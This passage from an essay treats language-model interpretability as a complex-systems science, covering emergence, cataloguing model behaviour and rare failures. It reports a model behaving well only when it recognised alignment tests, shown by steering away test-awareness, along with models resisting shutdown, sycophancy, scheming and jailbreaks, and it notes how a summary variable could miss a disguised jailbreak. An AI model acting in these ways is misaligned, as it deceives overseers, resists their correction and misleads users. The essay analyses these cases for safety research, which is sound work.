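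For systems that learn or evolve, Krakauer and colleagues ask for a description of both the large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it. In their examples, an animal's stripes are explained by two chemicals, one promoting pigment and the other inhibiting it, that spread at different speeds, and an insect colony's efficient foraging is explained by the chemical trails that each insect leaves. They say that none of these examples would count as emergence based on the large-scale property alone.

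The same demand turns a vague claim about a network into one that could fail. "Refusal is an emergent property of chatbots" predicts nothing. If a researcher instead claims that a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction in its activations, then removing that direction should make the model comply. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives this as an example of a testable mechanistic claim. The researcher would also have to say which models and requests she means and how often she expects to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as requiring causal and falsifiable explanations.

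Critics of the field should also make testable claims. The claim that networks are too emergent for circuits to explain them is untestable as it stands. A testable version would name a behaviour and predict that no circuit below a certain size reproduces it to within a certain error. Gao's sparse models would be evidence against some such predictions.

### Cataloguing what models do

Laughlin and Pines wrote that the central task of theoretical physics was now to catalogue and understand emergent behaviour, rather than to find the ultimate equations. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, propose a similar task for language models. They complain that researchers have thousands of scores for how well models perform tasks but lack a good vocabulary for describing the models' behaviour.

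If a new type of network had no attention, beat every transformer and cost too much for anyone to train again, methods for reading attention heads would be useless on it. Researchers could still ask whether it repeats itself more than its training text does, or copies its input when asked to paraphrase. Something similar happened when transformers replaced an older design called the LSTM. Researchers could learn nothing about transformers from pictures of an LSTM's internal gates, but "copying" remained a useful category because both kinds of network copy passages from their input.

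Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of the output from the prompt. Suppose half of a chatbot's users write in French and half in English, and it always replies in the user's language. Knowing this rule provides 1 bit of information about each reply. If each reply has 400 bits of uncertainty, the rule accounts for only 0.25 per cent of that uncertainty, though this may be the part someone cares about.

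A good rule should also be short. Otherwise, the best "rule" for a model that makes no random choices would be a copy of the model. Holtzman and colleagues therefore look for the rule that minimises

length of the rule + α × uncertainty that remains

where both are in bits and α sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. If the language rule takes 100 bits to write down, it is worth having when α is more than 100. One can think of α roughly as the number of replies one wants to predict. This is close to what a physicist wants from an effective theory, and the set of prompts over which one measures the uncertainty is the theory's range.

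The catalogue is meant to help mechanistic research, not replace it. Researchers noticed that transformers copy, then found attention heads that do the copying, and studying those heads led them to induction heads. Scores alone would not have prompted this work. A summarising model has to copy unfamiliar names, but a score for its summaries doesn't show whether it does. People read GPT-2's output and found that it would summarise an article followed by "TL;DR", and only afterwards measured how well it did.

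Some later work has followed the same order, whether or not this proposal inspired it. Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in chatbots' answers and then looked for its cause inside the models. To study why models sometimes resist being shut down, DeepMind's team has looked for the smallest change to the prompt that ends the resistance. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Potts points out that people detected this from its behaviour and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives). As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits contributed. Potts, who supports interpretability, concedes that improvements in safety have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing good surrounding software.

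### The same behaviour from different causes

The idea of a protectorate suggests a limit to this approach. Laughlin and Pines say that the theory underlying a protected state cannot be known until experiments reach energies high enough to escape protection. Researchers may learn little about a network's mechanism from its stable behaviour, as physicists learn little about a crystal's atoms from the way sound travels through it. This is an inference from the analogy, and no one has shown that trained networks are protected in the physicist's sense.

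The conclusion can be true even without protection, because two mechanisms look the same if they agree on the inputs that someone tests. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, for example, networks that had learned different rules gave different answers only on sentences where the rules disagree.

Something similar happened in 2025 with a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on it, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. The same score could come from a model that behaves well everywhere or from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If both kinds always pass, someone who thinks the first is nine times as likely as the second should still think so after a thousand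 passes.

A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic separated the two by changing the model's internals. They ran the model on a pair of prompts that differed in some respect and took the difference between its activations, which gave them a steering vector representing awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

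The model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use may differ from the 8 per cent, because the vector removed only part of the awareness and subtracting anything from a model's activations can have side effects. DeepMind's team says a core difficulty is checking that such a change in behaviour comes from the loss of awareness. The result is still strong evidence that the score of zero had more than one possible explanation, and that more tests of the same kind would not have distinguished between them.

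Physicists use X-rays to see what sound can't show them. Researchers studying networks can similarly use interventions and prompts far from those the developers tested. Mistakes are especially informative because different mechanisms tend to fail in different places. Gao's main argument for full understanding is that some explanations of a model's behaviour are very hard to tell apart from outside. He thinks this is especially true of whether a model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well as part of a hidden plan. He compares testing behaviour to finding a software bug by printing out one value at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger.

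The Sonnet case supports part of this. Looking inside the model settled a question that its behaviour had not, and the team needed no more than the very incomplete understanding of the model they had. They also had to suspect that the model was aware of being tested before they could make a vector for that awareness.

### Rare failures

Summary variables have a more serious weakness for safety. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and sometimes a single rhyming sentence is enough. One objection is that a description that averages over millions of parameters to produce one number will miss the jailbreaks developers need to prevent.

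Supporters of the physical approach can reply that a general principle can be useful without being precise or practical. Engineers can't learn how to build an engine from the second law of thermodynamics, but they can learn from it not to attempt perpetual motion. Supporters can also accept that features and circuits are valuable and ask only for more attention to other approaches. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it doesn't answer the objection, because nobody yet has a law for networks that rules out a jailbreak as the second law rules out perpetual motion.

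Physicists can usually ignore rare states because nobody can choose them. The chance that 100 molecules are all in the left half of a box is about one in 10³⁰, and an experimenter has no way to place them there one by one. But someone who types a prompt chooses every token. An attacker can search for the one input in a billion that works, so developers need to know whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find, much more than how rare it is.

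Ordinary tests can miss rare failures even when nobody is attacking the model. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If it had a million conversations a day, it would fail about 100 times daily.

The rule Holtzman and colleagues propose for choosing behaviours has the same problem, because it depends on average uncertainty. Suppose one reply in a million is a harmful exception, and describing the exception takes 50 bits but saves 400 bits on that reply. The average saving is 0.0004 bits per reply, so the formula would leave the exception out unless α were above 125,000. A safety researcher would have to weight replies by potential harm as well as frequency.

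Despite this objection, a single summary number could reveal some jailbreaks, because it can average over a network's parts without averaging over prompts. The strength of the refusal direction, for example, is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, and a developer can calculate it for each prompt. If a rhyming sentence works by suppressing refusal, this number should be unusually low for that prompt. If the sentence works by disguising the request as harmless, the number will also be low, but no lower than for a genuine request for a recipe, so a developer who watches only this variable will not notice the jailbreak. She would need another variable that tracks what the request is really about.

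Averages over prompts are enough when a researcher wants to know an average quantity, such as the loss or the number of mistakes in routine work, and the prompts resemble those she has tested. She needs more than averages when a single failure would be very damaging or when people are trying to cause one. Summaries calculated for each prompt can help in those cases if she has tested them against the attacks she expects. To rely on them against unforeseen attacks, she would need the kind of worst-case bound that Greenspan and colleagues hope for.

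Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would for now rely mainly on large and varied teams of people and AIs trying to make the model fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise. Anthropic's behavioural tests of Sonnet 4.5 broke down within months of his writing this.
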